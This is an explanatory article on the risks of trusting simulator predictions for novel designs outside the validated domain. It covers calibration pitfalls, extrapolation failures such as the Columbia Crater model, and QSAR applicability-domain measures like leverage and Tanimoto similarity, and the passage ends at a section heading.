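# Novel designs outside a simulator's validated domain of applicability

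## What it means for a simulator to be validated

A simulator is a computer model that predicts how a design would behave. Engineers use simulators to predict whether a beam will crack under load, and chemists use them to estimate how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein, before either has been made. Some simulators solve physical equations, and others learn the link between design and behaviour from data. Both kinds return a number for a very wide range of inputs. How much to trust that number depends on how well the simulator's past predictions matched measurements, and on how closely the new design resembles the ones used in those comparisons.

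A novel design, such as one with a new alloy, an extreme operating temperature or an odd shape, can take a simulation into conditions where nobody has compared its results with measurements. The designer, which may be a person, a search algorithm or an AI system, may not notice. The evaluator, who must decide whether to believe the simulated performance, then receives a figure that looks the same as the figures for familiar designs.

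### Verification, calibration and validation

Engineers do three things to a simulator before they rely on it, and the names are easy to confuse. *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) distinguishes them with an example. A wind tunnel accelerates air through a nozzle to eight times the speed of sound. The air cools as it expands, and below 80 kelvin it can condense and damage the models in the tunnel. The engineer wants to know whether the air reaching the test section stays above 80 K. The simulator calculates the temperature with simplified equations that treat the flow as one-dimensional and leave out viscosity.

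Verification means checking that the computer has solved those equations correctly. The program divides the nozzle into cells and computes an approximate solution. It gives 85.31 K with 128 cells, 85.82 K with 256 and 85.95 K with 512. These answers are converging toward about 86.00 K, so the coarsest grid is off by roughly 0.7 K. Verification also includes looking for coding mistakes, and none of it requires measurements of real air.

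Validation compares a simulator's outputs with measurements not used to calibrate it. Roy and Oberkampf set up comparisons at supply pressures of 7, 10 and 12 MPa. At 10 MPa, they compare the distribution of ten temperature readings, invented for illustration and ranging from 78.5 to 86.4 K, with the distribution the simulator gives. They measure the disagreement as the area between the two cumulative curves, which is 2.89 K. That is about four times the error from the coarse grid, and a finer grid would not remove it. They attribute such a mismatch mainly to wrong or missing physics in the model's equations, though poorly known inputs can contribute.

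In its standard for models and simulations, NASA (2024) defines calibration as adjusting a simulator's parameters to improve agreement with reference data. In the wind-tunnel case, an engineer could tune a constant until the simulated temperatures matched the ten readings. The match would prove very little, because the engineer chose the constant to produce it. Roy and Oberkampf (2012) point out in *Validation* that calibration produces a modified model, which still needs testing against new data.

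William Oberkampf, interviewed in *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023) from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, says that validating a model means assessing its accuracy at the conditions where data exist, and does not imply that the model is good or adequate. NASA uses a stricter sense, defining the domain of validation as the region of inputs where the simulator's responses "compare favorably" with the reference data. The stricter sense is more useful to an evaluator, and under it the validated domain is the range of conditions in which validation has shown a simulator to be accurate enough for a stated use.

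The National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction* describes validation as checking whether the real quantity lies within some tolerance of the prediction, where the tolerance depends on the intended use. An error of 3 K is harmless in a tunnel that runs 30 K above condensation but serious in one that runs 5 K above it. The use also determines which outputs matter. In systems biology, as *Making Models That Matter* (2026) points out, a model validated for the steady flow of material through a cell's reactions may fail to predict how those flows change over time. Finally, the use determines which conditions the test data should cover. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives the example of a city traffic model, which needs to be checked against rush hour rather than a quiet Sunday morning.

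### How the validated domain can relate to a design's conditions

Every validation experiment is a point in a space with one axis for each input, such as a material property, dimension, temperature or load. The validated domain is the region around and between those points. To get an answer between two of them, an engineer runs the simulator at the new point rather than averaging the old measurements. She assumes, as NAFEMS's *validation domain* describes, that the simulator's error there resembles its error at the neighbouring test points.

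A simulator may keep running outside the region where it has been validated. NASA distinguishes a model's domain of validation from what it calls the model's limits, the widest bounds within which the program still produces results, and notes that people can extrapolate in the region between them.

Each design will meet its own set of conditions in service. This set can relate to the validated domain in three ways, and varying the wind tunnel's operating range gives an example of each.

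- **Contained.** A tunnel that ran only between 7 and 12 MPa would stay among the tested pressures. The record of past errors bears directly on it.
- **Partly overlapping.** A tunnel that ran from 10 to 20 MPa would have evidence for the low end of its range and none for the high end. If the air comes closest to condensing at the high end, the evidence at the low end says little about whether the design passes.
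- **Separate.** A tunnel that ran only at 20 MPa would have no test data at its operating condition. This is the case that Roy and Oberkampf actually analyse.

Roy and Oberkampf's 20 MPa case also shows why distance along one axis can understate the problem. At the three tested pressures, the thin layer of slow air along the tunnel wall can safely be assumed smooth. At 20 MPa nobody knows whether it is smooth or turbulent, and a turbulent layer narrows the effective width of the tunnel. The prediction therefore involves a higher pressure and possibly a different kind of flow. A single run of the simulator gives 85.3 K, which is 5.3 K above the 80 K limit. After including the variation in supply temperature, the unknown state of the wall layer, the numerical error and an extrapolated estimate of the model's own error, they conclude that the chance of falling below 80 K could be as high as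 25%. They caution that beyond the tested conditions one has to give up assessing the model's accuracy and is left with an estimate.

How often designs fall outside the validated domain is partly a matter of opinion. Roy and Oberkampf say models are more commonly used where no experimental data exist, and Oberkampf told NAFEMS that engineers make large extrapolations much more often than they think. Roy and Oberkampf list four options for a design whose conditions exceed the tested ones: ignore the model's inaccuracy, calibrate the model at the tested conditions, extrapolate the measured error, or run more experiments, which is the only option that enlarges the validated domain.

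### Two gaps: surrogate to simulator, simulator to world

Simulators that solve physical equations are often too slow for a wide search. Designers therefore train a surrogate, a fast statistical model that imitates the slower simulator, and search with that. The surrogate's prediction can then be wrong for two separate reasons. For a design *x*, write *s(x)* for the surrogate's output, *m(x)* for the simulator's and *y(x)* for what a measurement of the built design would give. Then

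*s(x) − y(x) = [s(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − y(x)]*

The first bracket is the gap between surrogate and simulator, and the second is the gap between simulator and world. The two can add up or cancel, so a surrogate may land close to reality by luck while both gaps are wide. (When a surrogate learns directly from measurements there is no simulator in between, and a single gap remains.)

A recent laser design study shows the gap between surrogate and simulator. A semiconductor laser is a stack of thin crystal layers. In *Machine Learning Surrogate Model for Accelerating InGaAs/GaAs Quantum Well Laser Design*, Verrinder and Markham (2026) wanted to choose the layers by search. Harold, a commercial laser simulator, takes about 20 seconds per design on a laptop, so a million designs would take 231 days. They ran Harold on 4,999 designs that differed in 12 properties of the stack, then trained a small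 neural network on 3,499 of them to predict six outputs, including the threshold current, at which the device begins to lase, and the internal loss, a measure of the light the device wastes. The network evaluated a million designs in about two minutes.

In the training designs, the waveguide (the layers that help to confine the light) was 20 to 500 nanometres thick in total. To test the network beyond that range, Verrinder and Markham took the design with the lowest predicted threshold current, whose waveguide was 80 nm thick, and increased the thickness in steps to 1,000 nm while keeping every other layer fixed. They ran the network and Harold at each step. Past 500 nm the two sets of results diverged, and for internal loss the network immediately got even the direction of the trend wrong. Verrinder and Markham varied only one property of one starting design, and they expect the rate of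 divergence to depend on which property a designer changes. But the test shows directly that a model with a good test score can fail as soon as an input leaves the training range.

The sweep does not measure the gap between simulator and world, because it used Harold as the reference throughout. Verrinder and Markham state that the network inherits Harold's assumptions and approximations, and that they have not yet compared its predictions with real devices. The 500 nm boundary is a boundary of the network's training data and does not show where Harold's own validated domain ends. Harold could be accurate at 1,000 nm and poor at 300 nm, and the plot of network against simulator would look the same.

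Different uses of the word "validation" add to the risk of confusion. In machine learning, a "validation set" is data held back to guide training, and in this project it was 750 simulated designs. Researchers also often say they have validated a surrogate when they have rerun its best designs in the simulator. Neither involves physical measurements, so neither is validation in the engineering sense.

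It is also easier to check the network against Harold than to check Harold against a real laser. An evaluator who doubts the network's prediction can run Harold on the design in 20 seconds. To check Harold, somebody has to grow the crystal, make the laser and measure it, or the evaluator needs existing measurements of similar lasers.

### Three ways a simulated result can mislead

When a design does well in simulation and badly in reality, the cause may be a software defect, ordinary error inside the validated domain, or use of the simulator outside that domain. An evaluator should distinguish these causes because their remedies differ.

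A software defect that makes a program solve its equations wrongly is a failure of verification. For example, a search algorithm might find a bracket that appears very stiff because the program makes a mistake in joining two parts of the shape. The equations themselves may be sound for that bracket, but a second program that solves them without the mistake will not reproduce the result. Such defects are hard to allow for in advance. As Roy and Oberkampf observe, coding mistakes are by definition unknown, since programmers generally remove the ones they find.

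Every simulator has ordinary error, and the size of that error varies within the validated domain. Oberkampf says in the NAFEMS interview that a model tested at five conditions will have five different accuracies, because an approximation such as "the deflection is small" holds better at some conditions than at others. *Statistical Validation of Computer Models* (2026) proposes separate tests on subregions because a model that does well over the range as a whole may still fail in one part of it.

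The laser network's accuracy is also uneven inside its training range. Verrinder and Markham used Harold to rerun the 37 designs with the best trade-offs between threshold current and internal loss. For these designs, the network's error on threshold current averaged 3.39% and reached 26.5%, compared with an average of 1.92% on ordinary test designs. All 37 lay within the ranges that the training data covered, though probably near the edges. An evaluator can prepare for such errors by using known cases nearby to judge their likely size.

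Outside the validated domain, validation no longer helps engineers judge a simulator's predictions. A well-known case is the Crater model, which NASA used during the space shuttle Columbia's last flight in 2003 to assess damage from a piece of foam that had struck the orbiter. Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues recount the case in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, drawing on the accident board's report. Engineers built Crater for micrometeoroid impacts during the Apollo programme and later adapted it to the shuttle's heat-shield tiles. The foam was 400 times larger than the inputs for which Crater had been validated. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, but the engineers discounted the prediction and assumed that the foam had not gone through, partly because tests with small projectiles had shown that Crater overstated the depth of damage, and partly because the model did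 not account for a denser layer at the bottom of the tile.

The engineers applied a correction from inside Crater's validated limits to a case outside them. The board confirmed that Crater erred on the safe side within those limits, but found that its precision outside them was unknown. Nobody had grounds to say whether a bias measured on small projectiles would persist, shrink or reverse at 400 times the size. The case also shows that using a simulator outside its domain does not always make a design look better than it is. Crater's result was alarming, and people explained it away with evidence that did not apply.

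A prediction from outside the validated domain may well be right. Where the physics is simple and well understood, equations can hold far from the conditions in which they were tested. But neither bug-free code nor an excellent record on familiar designs shows that a simulator's equations suit a new one. NAFEMS's *Predictions Outside the Validation Domain* acknowledges that no single metric yet determines how far outside the domain a prediction can be trusted.

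When a simulator is used outside its validated domain, an evaluator needs a way to tell whether a particular design depends on conditions where nobody has checked the simulator. Bug-hunting and average error rates don't provide one. A more capable designer can search more widely and may propose designs further from the validation data, which is called drift. But it may also understand the simulator's limits better and stay within them. If drift is the stronger effect, the real pass rate (the share of designs passing in simulation that also pass when somebody builds and tests them) could fall while simulated scores keep rising.

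## How errors arise with new materials, extreme parameters and unusual shapes

Model-form error comes from wrong or missing physics in a simulator's equations, and no choice of constants removes it. Every simulator has some, and it caused most of the mismatch in the wind-tunnel example. Inside the validated domain it is often small, partly because the constants have been adjusted to match the data. Outside that domain the adjustment may stop working, and NAFEMS warns that model-form uncertainty quickly becomes the dominant unknown as inputs move further away.

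### How calibration hides missing physics

*Bayesian calibration of inexact computer models* (Plumlee, 2017) illustrates the mechanism with a falling ball that starts 8 metres up, already moving down at 1 m/s. Gravity, rounded to 10 m/s², speeds the ball up, and air resistance slows it. The simulator leaves out air resistance and gives the height after *t* seconds as 8 − *t* − *gt*²/2, where *g* is a constant to be calibrated. Plumlee points out that no choice of constants will make this formula match the real path at every moment.

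Yang Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, calculated that the simulator comes closest to the real path over the first second when *g* is set to 7.41, although its true value is 10. Putting both values into the formulas shows that the simulated ball stays within about 22 cm of the real ball for the whole second with *g* at 7.41, but ends 1.5 m too low with *g* at 10. An engineer would therefore prefer the wrong value, which fits better because it makes up for the air resistance missing from the simulator.

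When the real ball reaches the ground after 1.52 seconds, it is moving at 6.9 m/s, close to the speed at which drag balances gravity. The calibrated simulator has it landing after 1.34 seconds at 10.9 m/s, which is 58% too fast. Drag grows with the square of the speed, whereas a reduced *g* lowers the acceleration by the same amount at every speed. The reduced *g* therefore roughly makes up for the missing drag only over the range of speeds in the first second.

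The same thing happens in a constructed example in *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026), where minimising the squared error gives an estimate of 0.25 for a constant whose true value is 0. The quality of the fit does not reveal the error. An evaluator who knew the strength of gravity would immediately see that 7.41 is wrong, but many constants in engineering simulators have no independently known value to compare with.

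### Writing the discrepancy into the model

The standard way to make room for model-form error comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, who illustrated it with data from a release of radioactive material at Tomsk in Russia. In a slightly simplified form, each measurement *z* at conditions *x* is

*z = m(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε*

Here *m(x, θ)* is the simulator's output with its constants set to *θ*, *ε* is measurement noise, and *δ(x)* is the discrepancy, the difference between reality and the simulator at conditions *x*. The full version also multiplies the simulator's output by a fitted factor. Ordinary calibration in effect sets *δ* to zero everywhere, which attributes any mismatch to noise or a wrong *θ*.

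Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, studied the problems this assumption causes, using an example they call the simple machine, which turns effort into work. Its simulator is a straight line, *βx*, where *x* is the effort and *β* is the rate of conversion. In reality, friction takes a larger share as effort increases, and the output is 0.65*x*/(1 + 0.05*x*). The true value of *β* is 0.65, the slope at very low effort, where losses vanish.

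O'Hagan's lecture slides *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (2015) give the results of fitting the straight line with no discrepancy term. The figures below are estimates of *β*, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
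| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the true value lies about 3 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and more than 6 with 91. The extra data shrank the stated uncertainty but did not change the bias. In the first column, the estimate with 31 measurements is close to the true value by luck, and the estimate with 91 is further from it.

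If the straight line were correct, the best slope would be the same for every range of effort, but in the bottom row it falls from 0.605 to 0.529. An evaluator with enough data can look for a similar warning sign in a simulator by refitting it on separate parts of the validated domain and checking whether its constants change. O'Hagan notes, however, that even in this toy case it takes a lot of data to see any curvature.

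### Past the end of the data

The formulas also show what happens when the engineer uses the fitted line beyond the data. The next table compares the line with slope 0.565, fitted to unlimited data on efforts between 0.1 and 4, with reality and with a line that uses the true constant.

| Effort | Real output | Fitted line (0.565) | True constant (0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
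| 3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.26 | 2.60 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.39 | 3.90 |
| 10 | 4.33 | 5.65 | 6.50 |
| 20 | 6.50 | 11.30 | 13.00 |

The fitted line is 4% too high at the edge of the data, 30% too high at an effort of 10, and 74% too high at 20. The errors are even larger with the true constant. A simulator with physically correct constants can still extrapolate badly if its equations are incomplete, as this one is because it leaves out friction.

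O'Hagan's other example shows a similar problem with predicting a peak that lies beyond the data. An object sits in a hot medium that is itself cooling, so the object warms up and then cools. The simulator has two constants, one for the initial heating rate and one for the cooling. Fitted to 91 readings between times 0.1 and 1, it predicts a peak temperature of 19.4 at time 5.0, whereas the real peak is 12.2 at time 2.2. Yet the fitted heating rate is 10.57, fairly close to the true 10. When the readings run from 0.4 to 4 and so include the peak, the fitted heating rate is much worse, at 12.77, but the predicted peak is 11.9 at time 2.5. Predicting the peak accurately depended more on having data that included it than on getting the heating rate right.

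Adding a discrepancy term helps with some of this. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan represent *δ* by a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth curves. It fits the discrepancy near the data and returns to a preset average, here zero, further away. Predictions within the range of the data become accurate and improve with more data. The estimate of *β* becomes much less certain, as it should, but it still misses 0.65.

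This happens because the data cannot separate the two terms. For any value of *β*, some curve *δ(x)* makes the sum match reality. With *β* at 0.65 the curve bends downward as friction grows, and with *β* at 0.5 it has a different shape, but the totals are identical inside the data. Statisticians say that such a model is not identifiable. Outside the data, *δ* fades to zero and only the calibrated simulator remains, so the prediction depends on which *β* was chosen. In O'Hagan's example, the data stop at an effort of 4, and more measurements in that range do not improve the prediction at an effort of 6.

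A common recommendation is to include a discrepancy term, which *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), a review, says helps to prevent biased estimates because the constants are not adjusted to compensate for structural errors. But results from the simple machine suggest that the term does this well only when the engineer also supplies some knowledge of what the error looks like. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true constant only after requiring the discrepancy to be zero with zero slope at zero effort, and to be decreasing at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5, which is roughly what anyone who knows about friction would expect. O'Hagan adds that extrapolation also requires good knowledge of the discrepancy beyond the data, which he calls "seriously challenging".

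Later methods have the same requirement. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) repeats the simple machine example with a different statistical technique. It corrects the fit by assuming no discrepancy over the first third of the range and a shift of between 0 and 0.4 over the rest. The paper calls the example contrived and says the good result depends on good prior information.

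Yang Li and Xiong instead split the discrepancy into a part due to missing physics and a part due to a wrong constant, which works only if the engineer specifies the average size of the missing-physics part in advance. For the falling ball, assuming an average of zero gives a *g* of 7.76. Assuming a zero average over only the first half-second, while the ball is still slow and drag is weak, gives 8.94. Getting the true value of 10 requires assuming an average of 0.374 m over the whole second, which the engineer can calculate only if they already know the ball's real path.

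Jingyi Li and Xiong (2026) extend this approach in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*. In a test where the true constant is 2.5, their typical error with 61 measurements is about 0.01, compared with about 0.5 for the Kennedy and O'Hagan method and 0.8 for a least-squares fit. Their predictions outside the data are also closer to the truth than the least-squares predictions. But the method assumes by default that the missing-physics error averages to zero over the range of the data, which is exactly true in that test and false for the falling ball.

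### Extreme parameters

Many simulators contain closures, approximate formulas with fitted constants that stand in for physics the simulator does not resolve. A crash simulator, for example, does not follow the microscopic defects whose movement lets a metal bend. It uses a formula for the metal's strength. One common choice, the Johnson–Cook law, is

*σ = (A + Bεⁿ)(1 + C ln r)(1 − Tᵐ)*

where *σ* is the stress needed to keep deforming the metal, *ε* is how far it has already deformed and *r* is the speed of deformation relative to a reference speed. *T* is the temperature, scaled to run from 0 at a reference temperature to 1 at melting. Engineers fit *A*, *B*, *C*, *n* and *m* to laboratory tests.

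Because of the logarithm, every tenfold increase in strain rate (the change in relative length per second) adds the same amount of strength, about 6% of the strength at the reference rate if *C* is 0.025. That may fit well over the rates that a laboratory can easily reach. In copper, however, strength rises much more steeply once the strain rate passes somewhere between a thousand and ten thousand per second. The usual explanation is that the moving defects begin to meet a drag that hardly matters at lower rates. The law has no term for that drag, so a simulation of a very fast impact will tend to make copper too weak. Similarly, the temperature factor is a smooth curve, so it cannot reproduce the change in steel's crystal structure at high temperature unless somebody adds that change separately.

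A simulation can reach extreme strain rates even when everything in the design file looks ordinary. The designer specifies a shape and an impact speed, but the strain rate at the tip of a crack or the edge of a hole arises during the run, so an evaluator has to check the strain rates in the run itself.

Extrapolation to extreme values can also succeed. Jingyi Li and Xiong applied their method to the layered mirrors used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, a process for printing computer chips, and report accurate predictions at temperatures far above those in the calibration data. They made the comparison themselves, and it covers only one system. Such extrapolation is plausible where the same physical process continues to operate at the higher values, which is not the case for copper at high speed.

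### Unusual shapes

The eddies in turbulent flow are too small and numerous for engineers to simulate directly in most design work, so they usually compute the average flow and use a closure for the effect of the eddies. Most such closures treat turbulence as an extra viscosity, so that the mixing at each point is proportional to the shear rate of the average flow there. In the widely used *k–ε* closure, this viscosity is 0.09*k*²/*ε*, where *k* is the energy in the turbulence and *ε* here is the rate at which that energy dissipates. The 0.09 is based on measurements in simple flows, such as air moving along a flat wall, where turbulence gains energy about as fast as it loses it.

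On a strongly curved or blunt shape, the air can separate from the surface and form a region of reversed flow before it rejoins. Turbulence there depends on the upstream flow as well as the local shear, and the balance between turbulence production and dissipation behind the k-epsilon model's constant of 0.09 no longer holds. Even without separation, turbulence weakens along a convex wall and strengthens along a concave one, and a simple eddy-viscosity formula largely fails to capture the difference.

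In a NASA wind-tunnel experiment on a smooth hump, which became a standard test case after a 2004 workshop, the air separates about two-thirds of the way along the hump and rejoins the wall at about 1.1 hump lengths from the front. Common turbulence models place the separation about right but put the rejoining point near 1.25 hump lengths, which makes the separated region roughly a third too long. They predict too little turbulent mixing above the reversed flow, so the simulated outer air takes longer to return to the wall.

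An engineer could raise a constant in the closure until it predicted the flow over the hump correctly. The same change would alter the predicted mixing along flat walls, where the closure was already accurate, and might not work for another shape. Behind a sharp step, for example, the standard *k–ε* closure tends to predict too short a separated region. An evaluator may therefore not even know the direction of the error for a new shape, as with the Crater model.

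### New materials

When a design depends on a material nobody has made, the material's properties may come from simulating its atoms. These simulations use an interatomic potential, a function that takes the positions of atoms and returns their energy. The slope of that energy gives the forces, and its curvature gives the stiffness. Researchers now train neural networks as interatomic potentials, using data from quantum-mechanical calculations. These potentials are surrogates, as defined in the previous section, and "universal" ones are trained on data from a wide variety of materials.

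In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested three universal potentials: M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0. All three underpredicted energies and forces for surfaces, crystal defects, mixtures of elements in a crystal, atomic vibrations and the barriers that ions cross when moving through a solid. Deng and colleagues trace this to the training data, which consist mostly of atoms near their resting positions.

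A spring shows how an error that is small near rest can become serious farther away. Stretching a spring of stiffness *K* by a distance *u* stores energy *Ku*²/2. Suppose a learned potential has a stiffness 20% too low. It then underestimates the energy by *Ku*²/10, which is tiny near the resting position but 25 times larger when the displacement is five times larger. The error would show up in a test on a surface or a migrating ion, but hardly at all in a test on more near-resting structures.

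This error could mislead someone searching for better battery materials by making a poor ion conductor look like a good one. The rate at which ions hop over a barrier depends exponentially on its height. At room temperature, if a potential underestimates the barrier by 0.1 electronvolts, the predicted hopping rate will be too high by a factor of nearly 50.

Deng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning with a single additional data point largely removed the softening. This makes sense if a potential underestimates most forces by a similar proportion, because one well-chosen calculation is then enough to determine that proportion. The result is encouraging for evaluators, who can run a single quantum-mechanical calculation on most candidates.

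However, the result mainly concerns unusual arrangements of atoms, and a new material may also combine elements that rarely appear together in the training data. In that case there is less reason to expect the errors to share one common proportion, because the potential may model the bonding itself incorrectly. A correction based on quantum-mechanical calculations also leaves a gap between the simulation and the real material, since those calculations are approximations too.

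### Familiar parts in a new combination

A design can stay within the tested range on every input and still depend on physics that the simulator omits. Suppose engineers have validated a stress simulator on aluminium panels and on steel bolts. Someone then joins the panels with the steel bolts and puts the assembly in seawater. The two metals and the water form an electrical cell, and the aluminium corrodes. The simulator doesn't model electrochemistry, and tests on dry panels or dry bolts would not have revealed the omission.

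In terms of the discrepancy, if *a* describes one part and *b* the other, the error for the assembly can be written as

*δ(a, b) = δ₁(a) + δ₂(b) + δ₁₂(a, b)*

Tests on separate parts give information about only the first two terms. The third term is the error that arises when the parts interact, and it can be large even when the other two are close to zero.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State is probably the best-known real case, although its designers worked with hand calculations. Its steel girders and suspension cables were familiar, and its designers had allowed for the steady sideways push of winds much stronger than the one that destroyed it in November 1940. They had not allowed for the way a twisting deck changes the air flow around it, which drives further twisting. The case is not a pure one, because the deck was also unusually narrow and shallow for its length. But the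 same omission had gone unnoticed for decades because earlier bridges were stiffer and their decks barely moved.

NAFEMS describes a hierarchy of tests for large systems, from components through subsystems to the complete system. Component tests are cheaper, and are often the only tests a novel design has had. Tests can expose the interaction term only if they combine the parts and include the surroundings that bring it out, so the bolted panels would have passed a dry test.

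## Measuring a design's distance from the known data

An evaluator can rarely build and test every unfamiliar design before deciding whether to believe its simulated performance. An easier first step is to check how closely the design resembles those already in the data. To do this, the evaluator describes every design with the same list of numbers, called descriptors, each representing one feature such as a length, a temperature or a count of oxygen atoms. Each design is then a point in a space, and the evaluator can calculate how far a new design lies from the known ones.

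Many methods for measuring a design's distance from the known data come from cheminformatics, the use of computers to store, compare and predict the properties of molecules. Chemists developed them for models that predict a molecule's activity from its structure, but most work on any table of descriptors.

### The applicability domain

To find out whether a molecule is toxic, a chemist can make and test it or predict the answer with a quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model. This statistical model links descriptors of a molecule's structure to its activity, and chemists fit it to molecules that have already been measured.

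A model fitted to alcohols may fail on metal complexes. The applicability domain is the set of inputs for which chemists consider a model's predictions reliable.

Regulators care where that domain ends. The European Union's REACH law on chemical safety, which came into force in 2007, lets companies use QSAR predictions when experimental data are scarce, if they can justify the model. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had adopted five principles for such models in November 2004. As listed in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012), they say that a model should have a defined endpoint (the property it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, appropriate measures of its fit, robustness and predictive power, and, if possible, a mechanistic interpretation.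 *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* (Seal, Mahale and colleagues, 2025), a perspective with authors from many drug companies, repeats the list and specifies that the domain should be defined in terms of chemical structures.

No method for drawing the boundary is universally accepted, and some modellers don't draw one. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which covers models of thyroid disruption, found no explicit domain for 32 of them, or about 37%. For modellers who do draw one, the software library *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) offers 11 methods.

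An applicability domain is usually weaker than a validated domain. Most methods for defining one use only the descriptors of the training molecules, not the model's accuracy on them. They can show that a design is close to some of the training molecules, but someone still has to check that the model predicts those molecules well.

### Range boxes and leverage

The simplest method is a range box. The evaluator records the lowest and highest value of each descriptor in the data, and a new design passes if each of its values lies within the range for that descriptor. In the wind-tunnel example, the tested pressures of 7 to 12 MPa form a one-dimensional box.

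A box that spans the tested range of each variable can include combinations unlike any that were tested. Suppose engineers have tested beams from 1 to 10 metres long and from 5 to 50 cm deep, and all the long beams were deep. A beam 10 metres long and 5 cm deep falls inside the box, although nobody has tested anything like it. Principal component analysis can help by rotating the axes to follow the directions in which the data vary most. Length and depth rise together in the tested beams, so the long, shallow beam falls outside the rotated box. But a rotated box can still include an untested region in the middle of the data.

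Leverage measures how far a design lies from the centre of the data, taking into account how the descriptors vary together. For a design with descriptor vector *x*, it is

*h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x*

where each row of *X* holds the descriptors of one training design, with an extra 1 for the model's intercept. With *p* descriptors and *n* training designs, the average leverage of the training designs is (*p* + 1)/*n*. Chemists commonly set the warning threshold at three times that average, 3(*p* + 1)/*n*. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, which concerns a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, combines this threshold with a range box.

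The formula comes from linear regression, where the uncertainty in the fitted line at *x* is exactly *σ*√*h* if the measurement noise has standard deviation *σ*.

Suppose there is one descriptor, and engineers have tested designs at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. The mean is 10.5 and the squared distances from it add up to 665, so the leverage at *x* is

*h = 0.05 + (x − 10.5)²/665*

and the threshold is 3 × 2/20 = 0.3.

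| Position of the design | Within the tested range? | Leverage | Below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | Yes | 0.050 | Yes |
| 20 | Yes | 0.186 | Yes |
| 22 | No | 0.249 | Yes |
| 25 | No | 0.366 | No |

A design at 22 is an extrapolation, but it passes because the cut-off is about 23.4. This may be reasonable if a straight line describes the behaviour well, because the data determine the line almost as precisely at 22 as at 20. However, the leverage calculation assumes a straight line. For the simple machine in the previous section, leverage would measure how precisely the data determine the slope and would not reflect the friction that the line leaves out.

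Leverage is also lowest at the mean, even if there are no data there. Suppose *x* is a vibration frequency and the engineers tested only at 1 to 5 and at 16 to 20. The mean is still 10.5, and the leverage there is 0.10, compared with 0.25 at 20, where they did run a test. If the structure resonates at a frequency of 10, it will shake violently there, even though the leverage is close to its minimum.

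### Nearest neighbours and fingerprints

Measuring the distance to the nearest data, rather than to the centre, makes the gap in the vibration tests easy to find. Each tested frequency is 1 away from its nearest neighbour, but 10.5 is 5.5 away from the nearest tested frequency. Evaluators usually average the distances to the *k* nearest training designs, often five, so that a single odd training design can't make a whole region seem well covered by the data.

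Distance-based methods also need a threshold for deciding which designs are outside the domain. Sahigara and colleagues tried several and preferred the one that 95% of the training molecules would pass. With the same model, distance measure and 108 test molecules, the number outside the domain ranged from 1 to 31 depending on how they set the threshold. A single threshold also suits some regions better than others, since neighbours are further apart where data are sparse. In *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013) therefore let the threshold vary with the local density of the data.

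Distance also has no unique definition. If two beams differ by 1 metre in length and 1 cm in depth, the distance between them will be very different depending on whether the engineer records both dimensions in millimetres, or length in metres and depth in centimetres. Evaluators usually rescale each descriptor by its spread in the data. This removes the effect of units, but it gives every descriptor the same importance, whether or not it affects performance.

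Molecules don't have an obvious length and depth, so chemists often describe them by fingerprints. To make a Morgan fingerprint, a program takes each atom in turn, looks at the atoms within a few bonds of it, and converts each such fragment into a position in a list of, typically, 2,048 bits. A bit is 1 if the molecule contains a matching fragment and 0 if it doesn't. Chemists compare two fingerprints by their Tanimoto similarity,

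*T = c/(a + b − c)*

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of 1s in each fingerprint and *c* is the number that they share. If one molecule has 40, the other has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. Identical fingerprints score 1. The usual measure of familiarity is a new molecule's highest similarity to any molecule in the training set.

There is no natural cut-off here either. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) examined 18,992 candidate molecules that a model had rated more than 99% likely to have an odour. Of these, 93.0% were inside the domain with a threshold of 0.2465, which came from the training data, but only 55.7% were inside with a threshold of 0.40.

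Tanimoto similarity gives every fragment equal weight, but a small change in one fragment can greatly change a molecule's behaviour, which chemists call an activity cliff. *Study of the Applicability Domain of the QSAR Classification Models* (Luque Ruiz and Gómez-Nieto, 2018) describes a molecule with 23 neighbours from the opposite activity class that are closer to it than any molecule of its own class. A model that relies on similarity will almost certainly misclassify this molecule, however many neighbours it has.

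In *When Molecular Similarity Works*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) built test sets around this problem from a collection of small organic molecules. The median similarity between a test molecule and its nearest training molecule was 0.57 to 0.59, so none of the sets lacked coverage. The error was still at least 15% higher in regions with many cliffs than in smooth ones. However, the pairs they count as cliffs have a mean similarity of only about 0.04 to 0.11, so the result is weaker evidence about nearly identical molecules than the word "cliff" suggests.

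### Density estimates

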